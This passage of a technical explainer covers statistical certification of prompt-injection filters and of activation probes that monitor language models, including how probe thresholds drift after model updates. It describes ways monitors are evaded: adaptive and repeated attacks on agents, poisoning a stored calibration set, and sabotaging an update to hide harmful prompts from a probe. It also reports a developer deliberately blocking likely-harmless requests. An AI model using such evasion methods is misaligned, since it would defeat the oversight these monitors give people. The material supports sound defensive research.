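An operator can compare hundreds of thresholds on a score using one sample without the correction, because raising the threshold can only add misses. The operator can start at the lowest threshold and move up, stopping at the first one that fails. They would end up with a threshold that breaks the limit only if the lowest threshold whose true miss rate is too high passed its test, which happens with a probability of at most δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this procedure, *fixed sequence testing*, for any candidates that researchers can order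 without looking at the calibration data. Prompts have no natural order. Any order fixed in advance would be valid, but one bad prompt near the start would end the search.

The operator can also avoid the correction by splitting the sample. With 100 attacks and 20 candidates, they could choose a filter on 50 attacks and certify only that one on the other 50. If it misses none of those, the upper limit on its miss rate is 4.5%, slightly lower than the 5.2% with the correction. But the operator gets only one attempt, and a filter that did well by chance on the first 50 may fail on the rest.

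### Certifying a fixed pool

Before Jawad and colleagues, *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach to certify prompts from a fixed set, for chatbots and other uses. One example combines five instructions with five sample conversations into 25 candidate prompts, and keeps those that limit toxic answers.

The first of Jawad and colleagues' two procedures, *certified prompt search* (CPS), applies this approach to filters:

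1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and run GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, on each. This gives 20 candidate prompts.
2. Count each prompt's misses on the certification attacks, and calculate its Clopper–Pearson limit with δ divided by 20.
3. Keep the prompts whose limit is at or below the target miss rate.
4. Among these, choose the prompt that allows the most harmless requests in the certification set.

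If no prompt passes, CPS returns nothing. The training data must be separate because the correction accounts for only the 20 finished prompts, not the many drafts GEPA discarded.

The proof also covers the last step, choosing among the certified prompts. With about 900 harmless requests in the certification set, the chosen prompt has a 90% probability of allowing a share of harmless requests within 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt's share. With 248 harmless requests, this margin grows to 22 points.

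### Searching with limited access to the certification data

CPS cannot improve a poor pool of candidate prompts. If an operator looked at which prompts failed, rewrote them and tested again on the same data, the new prompts would depend on the certification data, and correcting for the number of prompts tested would no longer be enough to preserve the guarantee.

Testing each prompt on fresh data would solve this, but it would take much more data. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) point out that the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of analyses. Jawad and colleagues' second procedure, CRISP, tests up to 41 prompts. Their largest certification set has 903 attacks, which would leave 22 for each prompt if divided equally. After a correction for 41 candidates, a prompt that missed none of its 22 attacks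 would still have an upper limit of 24% on its miss rate.

CRISP uses the same certification attacks throughout but restricts what the search can learn from them. In each round, a language model writes up to two new prompts. It rewrites the best certified prompt to allow harmless requests that the filter wrongly blocked, and the most promising uncertified prompt to block attacks it missed. The examples it sees all come from the training data. Each new prompt then goes through *Guess and Check*, a method from Rogers and colleagues:

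1. **Guess.** Calculate the prompt's limit on the training attacks. If it exceeds the target, reject the prompt without touching the certification data.
2. **Check.** Otherwise calculate the limit on the certification attacks. If the training limit is higher, release that one, so that the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. **Round.** If the check fails, release a rounded version of the certification result with a safety margin, and record a failure.

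The search receives so few different responses that one could in principle list every course it might take before seeing the certification data. The proof divides δ among all the prompts on these courses, just as the Bonferroni correction divides it among a fixed pool. Each check uses up part of δ, and failures use up more because they reveal more. The search stops when no valid rounding remains.

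Later prompts therefore need stronger evidence. With δ at 10%, the first check allows a 3.7% chance of error. If every check succeeds, the second allows 0.9% and the tenth 0.04%. CPS allows 0.5% for each prompt. A small training set can end the search early. For example, with a 10% limit and 58 training attacks, even a prompt that caught every attack could not pass the guess stage after the fourth check.

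### How many harmless requests get through

Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on two collections of prompt injections. BIPIA contains attacks hidden in documents such as emails, with 903 used for certification and 294 for testing. Deepset contains direct attacks, with 149 used for certification and 55 for testing. The filters were two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini, and δ was set to 10%. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of test attacks missed and the second is the share of harmless requests allowed.

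| Filter model | Limit on misses | CPS, BIPIA | CRISP, BIPIA | CPS, Deepset | CRISP, Deepset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6%, 84% | 2%, 58% | none certified | 2%, 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12%, 86% | 11%, 86% | 5%, 97% | 13%, 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25%, 88% | 20%, 86% | 16%, 96% | 11%, 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | none certified | 1%, 78% | none certified | 4%, 94% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | none certified | 14%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 5%, 99% |
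| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% | 15%, 100% | 9%, 100% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. CPS certified no prompt in four of the twelve settings, while CRISP certified one in all twelve.

The small sample helps explain why CPS failed on Deepset at the 10% limit. A prompt could miss at most five of the 149 certification attacks (3.4%) and still pass. Without the correction for 20 candidates, it could have missed nine. The correction matters much less on BIPIA, where a prompt can miss up to 67 of 903 attacks (7.4%), compared with 78 without it. CPS therefore probably failed on BIPIA with GPT-5.4 mini because the candidate prompts themselves missed too many attacks. When the researchers ran GEPA once on the full training data, its prompt for that model missed 40% of the test attacks.

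CRISP succeeded more often, but its prompts were not always better. With GPT-4o mini and a 10% limit on BIPIA, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of harmless requests, while CPS's prompt blocked 16%. Most of CRISP's gains came in the early rounds. In a separate run on BIPIA with GPT-5.4 mini and a 20% limit, the starting prompt failed certification. The best certified prompt allowed 50% of harmless test requests after one round, 82% after five and 83% after ten, with no change over another 30 rounds.

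One split of the data cannot show how often a 90% guarantee holds, so the researchers also ran CRISP on 50 random splits of BIPIA with GPT-4o mini. At the 20% limit, it certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit on test data, with an average miss rate of 9%. At the 30% limit, it certified a prompt in all 50 splits, and all 50 stayed within the limit, with an average miss rate of 15%. CRISP is more conservative than its guarantee requires, which accounts for some of the harmless requests it blocks.

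Jawad and colleagues compared these results with the unoptimised starting prompt and with three optimisers that aim for the highest average accuracy without certification. Each cell again gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless requests allowed.

| Uncertified prompt | GPT-4o mini, BIPIA | GPT-4o mini, Deepset | GPT-5.4 mini, BIPIA | GPT-5.4 mini, Deepset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
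| Starting prompt | 60%, 90% | 29%, 92% | 38%, 93% | 35%, 97% |
| ProTeGi | 19%, 80% | 7%, 95% | 15%, 78% | 11%, 99% |
| GEPA | 33%, 90% | 16%, 95% | 40%, 95% | 15%, 100% |
| MIPROv2 | 37%, 88% | 29%, 97% | 21%, 88% | 24%, 99% |

The optimisers' miss rates range from 7% to 40%, and an operator cannot set the rate in advance. An operator could still certify one of these prompts afterwards, but the study does not include this comparison. ProTeGi's prompt for GPT-5.4 mini missed 15% of the 294 BIPIA test attacks. If an operator had chosen that prompt before testing it on those attacks, the Clopper–Pearson limit on its miss rate would be about 18%. Tuning one prompt and certifying it would therefore have met the 20% limit in a setting where CPS found nothing. CRISP still did better there, allowing 85% of harmless requests, compared with 78% for ProTeGi's prompt.

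The same applies to PIGuard, a smaller model trained to detect prompt injections. It missed 15% of the BIPIA attacks and allowed 86% of harmless requests, close to CRISP's results at the 20% limit. Other ready-made filters did far worse. Google's Model Armor missed 94% of the BIPIA attacks, and Meta's Prompt Guard allowed only 14% of Deepset's harmless requests.

Certification did not improve the trade-off on every task. When the filter had to stop a chatbot from revealing its confidential instructions, with a 30% limit on misses, the CPS prompt missed 21% of leaks and allowed 78% of harmless replies. ProTeGi's prompt allowed the same share of harmless replies but missed only 15% of leaks.

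### Attackers who adapt

The certificate assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the certification attacks, but attackers have an incentive to change that distribution. If a filter misses 5% of known attacks, someone who finds one of the missed attacks can keep sending it, and the filter will miss it every time. Tuning a threshold on an ROC curve has the same weakness.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, measured how much attackers gain by adapting. The strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of attempts. Attacks that a red team designed for that model succeeded in 81% of attempts, on tasks the team had not used to develop them. The model is old and the test had no separate filter, but a filter certified only on existing attacks would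 likewise be more vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

Attackers can also try more than once, but the certificate limits the miss rate only for a single attempt. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 tries has an 88% chance of at least one success. CAISI repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. When Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 tries per attack on BIPIA, CRISP's GPT-4o mini prompt for the 10% limit let through at most 2 of 30 attacks, while GEPA's prompt let through about 24.

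Miss rates can change greatly even when nobody targets a particular filter. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors on Deepset, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate, and applied them unchanged to other data, including BIPIA. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the type of attack. These thresholds had no guarantee on misses, but the range shows that results on one collection of attacks are a poor guide to results on another.

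The mix of attacks also changes over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) collects 3,900 *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. They span February to December 2023, so researchers can test detectors on attacks newer than the detectors' training data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a conformal test of whether incoming attacks still match any of the sources used for calibration. If the test raises an alarm, an operator could collect new attacks and certify the filter again.

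Operators could also certify a filter on attacks that a red team designed against it. This would take a lot of work for CPS or CRISP, which compare many prompts on the same attacks, because the red team would have to design new attacks for each prompt. The certificate would cover attackers who work like the red team, but not more skilled ones.

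## Probes inside language models: thresholds after the model changes

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs an alert score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, while a small separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

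A probe depends on the internals of one model. When the developer updates that model, the same prompt produces different activations and therefore a different score, but the threshold stays the same.

### Thresholds that cap false alarms

Operators usually have plenty of harmless traffic and few confirmed attacks, so they tend to set a probe's threshold to limit false alarms. The binomial rule from the mass-killing study works here if safe and unsafe cases are swapped. The operator ranks the scores of harmless cases from highest to lowest, and the same formula gives the rank of the score to use as the threshold. The minimum sample sizes are the same but apply to harmless cases.

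This calculation uses no unsafe cases, so its guarantee on the false alarm rate holds even for a probe that catches nothing. With the two normal distributions from the earlier examples, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate misses 63% of unsafe cases.

Harmless traffic also changes more slowly than attacks. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) relies on this to keep a security detector's scores comparable from one release to the next. The method converts each new version's scores into false alarm rates measured on harmless samples. In one test, the actual rate differed from the stated rate by at most 2.3% in relative terms, for rates between 0.1% and 10%.

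### How developers set their thresholds

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a monitor for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They set most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the first stage of a two-stage version, they instead chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks by internal red teams. This sent about 10% of traffic to a second, more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the operator can tolerate many of them.

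In the final version, a probe does the first check. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues set no limit on the miss rate. As evidence on misses, they report that red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) chose thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. On the data used to set the threshold, it gave the false alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate, which picks the point where the ROC curve has a slope of 10. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, this weighting would treat one miss as equal to about 1,000 false alarms. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google now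 runs in Gemini.

On new data, the selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The probe's design mattered greatly for longer prompts. An older design missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed in prompts with huge amounts of code, compared with 3% of those longer attacks for the selected probe.

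Anthropic went much further towards avoiding misses with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. SC Media reports that the model's cybersecurity safeguards first check its activations, then run a classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger than in any earlier launch. According to company figures in The Hacker News (2026), the safeguards switched users to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, including those where the block was justified.

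Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology questions too. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier later cut these switches by about 85% while still generally catching harmful and dual-use research requests. The improvement came from both a better score and a less cautious boundary. None of these announcements gives a target miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many misses the margin prevents.

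### One task counts as one case

An AI agent may call its model dozens of times during one task, and a probe can score every call. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Calls within a task also share instructions, documents and tools, so they are not independent calibration cases. For example, one unusual but harmless task can produce 20 high scores.

Gao therefore takes the highest harmless score from each task as a single data point. A 5% limit at δ = 5%, which usually requires at least 59 cases, then requires at least 59 independent harmless tasks, however many calls each contains. In one of Gao's tests, 2,237 browser actions came from so few kinds of task that only 28 could be used to measure false alarms.

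Whether the threshold is set per call or per episode also changes how useful a probe looks. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that detects when an agent is about to leak information. With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught most leaking calls during development, but it also raised an alert in a sizeable share of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless episodes instead, the probe caught only about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak.

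Gao asks whether there are enough harmless tasks to certify a threshold for any such alarm, whether the alarm still catches anything at that threshold, and whether the limit carries over to new tasks. The answers differed across four tests.

| Event to predict | Harmless units for calibration | Area under the curve | False alarms, detection at 5% limit | False alarms, detection at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
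| High-stakes request | 69 | 0.945 | 1%, 50% | 2%, 65% |
| Model refuses a request | 372 | 0.934 | 2%, 72% | 9%, 78% |
| Agent obeys injected instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 19%, 53% |
| Web agent fails its task | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The web-agent probe had only 23 harmless units, too few to set a threshold, since even a 10% limit requires 29. With 23 units, the lowest limit that can be certified is 12.2%.

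In the test with injected instructions, each unit was a set of ten attempts at the same task. A second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 when Gao scored each attempt separately, but it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit on false alarms. The area under the curve covers all thresholds, and this probe separated safe from unsafe cases well only at thresholds that produced too many false alarms.

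The same test failed on the third question. The main probe's threshold had a certified false-alarm limit of 10%, but 14 of 75 harmless cases set off an alarm. Gao calculates that this would happen less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. Only the users' tasks had changed, while the model and the probe stayed the same.

### Updating the model under a fixed threshold

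In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with an updated version, kept the probe, threshold and prompts the same, and measured both error rates again. They tested 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two data sets, giving 18 comparisons, and averaged each result over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

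The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in the other seven. The table shows five of the 18.

| Update | False alarm rate multiplied by | Detection before | Detection after | Area before | Area after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| OLMo 2, base to first chat training | 5.9 | 71% | 90% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
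| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| OLMo 2, later chat training | 1.05 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two figures because it is an average over the splits. The last row is more dangerous because the probe's miss rate rose from 26% to 63% while false alarms fell, so an operator who watched only the number of alerts might have taken the change for an improvement.

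Eight of the ten large increases came from the first group of updates, most of which turned a base model into a chat model. Only three of the nine later updates, which were mostly to models already trained for chat, changed the false alarm rate by a factor of two or more. Chatbot operators are more likely to face the second kind of update. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

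The area under the ROC curve changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons. As with the fire detectors, the area depends only on the order of the scores. An update that adds the same amount to every score leaves the curve unchanged, but the old threshold now gives a different point on it. The next table shows this for the two normal distributions, where the area under the curve is 0.92 in every column.

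| Threshold chosen for | Before the update | All scores rise by 1 | All scores fall by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 1% false alarms, 63% missed | 9% false alarms, 25% missed | 0.04% false alarms, 91% missed |
| 5% missed | 36% false alarms, 5% missed | 74% false alarms, 0.4% missed | 9% false alarms, 26% missed |

These figures are the same whether the operator read the threshold off a ROC curve or calculated it with a guarantee. Both methods set the threshold on the old score scale, so it stops being valid when that scale shifts. A high-probability guarantee leaves some room for error, but too little. A threshold that missed 2% of unsafe cases before the update would miss about 15% after scores fell by 1. More calibration cases from before the update would not help.

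Earlier research had looked mainly at the area under the ROC curve. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes in 2,520 combinations of model, task, layer, update and training sample. The area fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases when the update only stored the model's numbers less precisely, and in 43% of cases after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. A smaller area means the probe separates safe from unsafe cases less well, which a new threshold cannot fix.

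None of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons would have raised concern under Duan's criteria. Across 156 combinations of update, data set and layer, a rule based on those criteria detected only 2% of the cases where the false alarm rate had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts now reached the threshold detected 94% of these cases and correctly cleared 89% of the other combinations. An operator should therefore check the error rates at the threshold in use, as well as the area under the ROC curve.

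### Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts

The easiest fix is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold from their scores. Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 prompts in the first group of updates. In all nine comparisons, the average false alarm rate returned to within 2% of its 1% target without new labels.

Resetting the threshold did not restore the old detection rate. In the first Mistral comparison, the detection rate was 40% before the update, 79% after it with the old threshold, and 35% after the reset. The reset succeeds for an operator with a false alarm budget, but an operator who cares mainly about misses would have done better to keep the old threshold.

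The reset doesn't guarantee with high probability that the false alarm rate stays within the target either. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, it sets the threshold at about the tenth-highest score, which leaves a 46% chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 1%. The binomial rule at δ = 5% would use the fifth-highest score, which would lower the average false alarm rate to 0.5% but reduce detections even further.

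The repair can fail if even a few of the stored harmless prompts are actually harmful. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, those ten had the highest scores in the set and raised the threshold. The probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts in every comparison. Someone who can write to the stored set could do this deliberately, and undetected attacks in the set could have the same effect by accident.

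Using unlabelled traffic instead of stored prompts is risky for the same reason. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the share of traffic above the threshold constant across the update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% at the same time as the update, the method raised the threshold, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

Another repair translates the new model's activations back into the old model's, so that the probe receives the kind of input it was trained on. Duan found that this repaired all 111 damaged cases in one set of tests, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. In Shire and Kim's tests, one version of the translation left the false alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and another version did so in 13. The operator therefore still has to check the threshold after this repair.

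### Recalibrating a limit on misses

To guarantee a new limit on the miss rate, the operator needs unsafe cases scored using the new model. If the probe reads only users' prompts, the operator can reuse old attacks, because a harmful prompt is still harmful after an update. As few as 59 attacks are again enough for a 5% limit on the miss rate, provided that nobody used them to train the probe and that future attacks resemble them.

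New cases are necessary when the attacks or the model's behaviour has changed. For example, a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey injected instructions needs new runs, because the updated agent may resist attacks that worked before and obey injected instructions that it previously ignored. People then have to label those runs.

Testing a probe on harmful prompts can also reveal sabotage that testing on harmless prompts misses. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and trains the model to hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe. For one of three categories, this worked in three of five attempts without triggering either the check on the area under the ROC curve or a check on the scores of harmless prompts. Checking the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed every successful attack. However, the researchers designed this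 check after seeing the attacks and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

Frequent updates require more data. If an operator recalibrates every month and wants 95% confidence that all 12 thresholds in a year meet the 5% limit, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum from 59 unsafe cases to 107. The operator can rescore the same 107 cases each month, as long as they are still typical of current attacks and are not used in training.

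### Known and gradual shifts

When the operator knows how the mix of attacks has changed, *weighted conformal calibration* can adjust for it. Each unsafe calibration case gets a weight $w_i$, equal to how common its kind is now divided by how common it was in the calibration set. For a new case with weight w, the threshold is the largest τ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i<\tau} w_i + w}{\sum_i w_i + w}\le\varepsilon.$$

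With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration attacks were direct requests and 20 were hidden in documents, and that future attacks will be split evenly between the two types. Each direct request then gets a weight of 0.625 and each hidden attack a weight of 2.5, and the 100 cases provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

The average guarantee still holds if the weights are correct and the scores within each kind of attack keep the same distribution. Weighting cannot account for a kind of attack that was absent from the calibration set. It also cannot correct for a model update by itself, because an update changes the scores of identical prompts, so the operator must first rescore the calibration prompts.

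*Online conformal calibration* instead adjusts the threshold as results come in. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the system missed the t-th unsafe case and 0 if it caught it. The threshold then moves by

$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\gamma(\varepsilon-m_t),$$

where γ is the step size. A miss lowers the threshold a lot and a catch raises it slightly. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold cannot drift far outside that range, and adding up the steps shows that the average miss rate over T unsafe cases differs from ε by at most (1+γ)/(γT). This holds for any sequence of cases, even if attackers adapt or the model changes halfway through.

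With γ = 0.05, though, the bound guarantees that the average is within five percentage points of the target only after 420 unsafe cases. It also allows many misses in a row right after an update, as long as there are fewer later.

The feedback requirement is harder to meet, because the operator must find out about every unsafe case, including the ones the system missed. If staff review only alerts, they can confirm only the unsafe cases that the system caught. The threshold then rises after each confirmed case and never comes down, so the system misses more and more unsafe cases, and none of the misses are recorded. Staff could find some of them by randomly checking conversations without alerts, but if one in 10,000 of those conversations is harmful, they would have to read about 10,000 to find each one.
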